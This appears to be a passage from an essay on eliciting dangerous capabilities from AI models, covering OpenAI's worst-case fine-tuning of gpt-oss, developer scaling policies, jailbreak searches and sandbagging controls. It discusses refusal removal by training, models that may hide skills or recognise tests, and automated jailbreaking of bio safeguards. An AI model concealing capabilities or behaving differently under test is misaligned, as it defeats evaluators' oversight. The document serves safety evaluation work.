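For a model that people can only prompt, the evaluator should count prompts. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a million similar attempts by customers could succeed about 3,000 times. She therefore needs to try roughly as many prompts as customers will, or search more cleverly than they would. She should also consider who could write the prompt, because a novice couldn't get the difficult steps of a procedure from the model with a prompt that needs an expert to supply them.

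Teaching the model a skill is fair when a company plans to publish the weights, because victims of an attack are harmed just the same whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the attacker. In the probability example, f would no longer measure errors, because models that lack the skill but improve with training are dangerous too, and the evaluator wants to count them. But someone with a large enough budget could teach the skill to almost any capable model. If the same training works just as well on models that are already public, publishing another adds little danger.

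The standard is strictest for claims that a model is concealing something or knows something its answers don't show. For separate facts, an evaluator can meet it by asking about facts the extractor never supplied. For skills, she needs to compare the model with a similar one, even if the extractor is small, because a single game of tic-tac-toe could teach a model enough to pass.

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Suppose fine-tuning for $50,000 makes a model good at breaking into computer systems, and does the same for a comparable model that has never seen any security material. This result would give no reason to suspect the model of sandbagging, but it would be a strong reason not to publish the weights if no public model could match it.

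### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss were an unusually thorough attempt to meet the standard for released weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own reward-based training methods on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model.

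Rewarding compliance brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero without reducing its score on a general science test. The biology training used a mixture of public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so o3, another OpenAI model, was used to insert errors into published protocols, and gpt-oss was trained to find them.

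Even with that extra training, it still scored below the expert baseline on protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other internal biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for High capability.

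Training made less difference to the hacking results. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 exercises and held back a professional-level set for the final test. The score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, using its tools clumsily and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

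They also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, which didn't help, and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, which improved results only slightly. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might manage that many when searching public code for weaknesses, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

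Wallace and colleagues treat poor performance on these hacking tests as a strong indicator that a model lacks key skills. Their evidence is better than reward-based training alone would provide, because they also trained the model on correct demonstrations. Such demonstrations have undone most of the artificial locks that researchers have tried them on, but they did not improve performance here. In biology, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on rewards. Jang and colleagues later simulated that set-up with models trained to resist it, and the models' scores stayed low. Nobody has evidence that gpt-oss was resisting, but the biology result would have been more convincing if the same method had recovered the skills of locked versions of gpt-oss.

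The study probably underestimates what attackers could do. The hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model worked with fairly simple tools. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from the pre-training data, and the researchers didn't try putting it back. But they found that gpt-oss matched another OpenAI model, o4-mini, on biology after seeing only about half as much biological data, so restoring the missing documents might not have helped much. Because a company can't recall published weights, the relevant attackers also include people in later years with cheaper computing and better tools.

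The comparison with other open models errs in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do and overstated gpt-oss's advance. They concluded that gpt-oss added little risk. They also warn that a series of small increases could take open models to a dangerous level, which comparing each release with the previous one would not reveal.

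### What developers commit themselves to

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues cited plans by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to use fine-tuning when testing for dangerous capabilities. A plan to fine-tune leaves open how much to spend, whose data to use and how to check that the training worked.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records in its change log that the company's original testing rules included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below dangerous thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these rules with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can go out of date. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice make a similar commitment.

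The newer requirement is closer to the right standard for misuse. An attacker's budget doesn't depend on what a model cost to train, so 1% may be far too much or far too little, depending on the threat. But an outsider can check whether a company spent 1% far more easily than whether it correctly guessed what adversaries would do.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, doesn't specify how much effort Anthropic must put into extraction or whether it must fine-tune a model before relying on a low score. The company instead commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publishing its evidence in regular reports. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model with its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the decision depended heavily on inferring from test results that a capability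 was absent. The new policy is more flexible, but it contains fewer specific commitments that readers can hold the company to if a report describes only a weak extraction attempt.

This change partly reflects how hard the inference had become. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's view, the available biology tests could neither rule out nor prove a high risk. By August, there were also few low scores to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The same report says OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. That is the right burden of proof, since failing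 to show that a dangerous skill is absent is a reason for caution.

OpenAI's gpt-oss model card sets a clear standard for published weights, which is to test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. OpenAI's tests largely met that standard, apart from the gaps already described.

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so the prompt standard applies to most of its customers. Its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports that a helpful-only version of the model was still far from able to run an influence operation by itself. This is a generous test of misuse by prompting, because ordinary customers don't get a version without refusals. It isn't a good test for sandbagging, because training against refusals didn't unlock the models in the auditing game.

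Anthropic has also compared its own search for prompts with that of outsiders, which is close to what the prompt standard requires. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks that get past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The goal was to match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the two on its biological safeguards and declared the goal met in October 2026. But a jailbreak shows only that the model will answer, not how good its answer could be.

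The system card for Mythos 5.2 describes a more direct test of that, in which teams of experts worked on difficult biological and chemical tasks with the model's help. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

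The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, and some of that trouble had nothing to do with the model's ability. So the low feasibility scores may partly reflect a faulty extractor, and a determined attacker might fix the software first. The blogger agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but complains that it's unclear what score would have reached it. The complaint is justified, because nobody can tell a failed extraction from a successful one without a pass mark fixed beforehand.

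The evidence about concealment is the hardest to judge from outside. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. A convincing answer would include the control for absence, in which the company locks a skill in a copy of the model and shows that its usual extractors recover it. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't require this control.

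Outside experts could ask for it if they had enough access. The UK AI Security Institute and METR were among those who tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But when METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August risk report, they had only the report itself to work from (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They could examine Anthropic's reasoning but could not check whether the training runs and tests behind it had worked.
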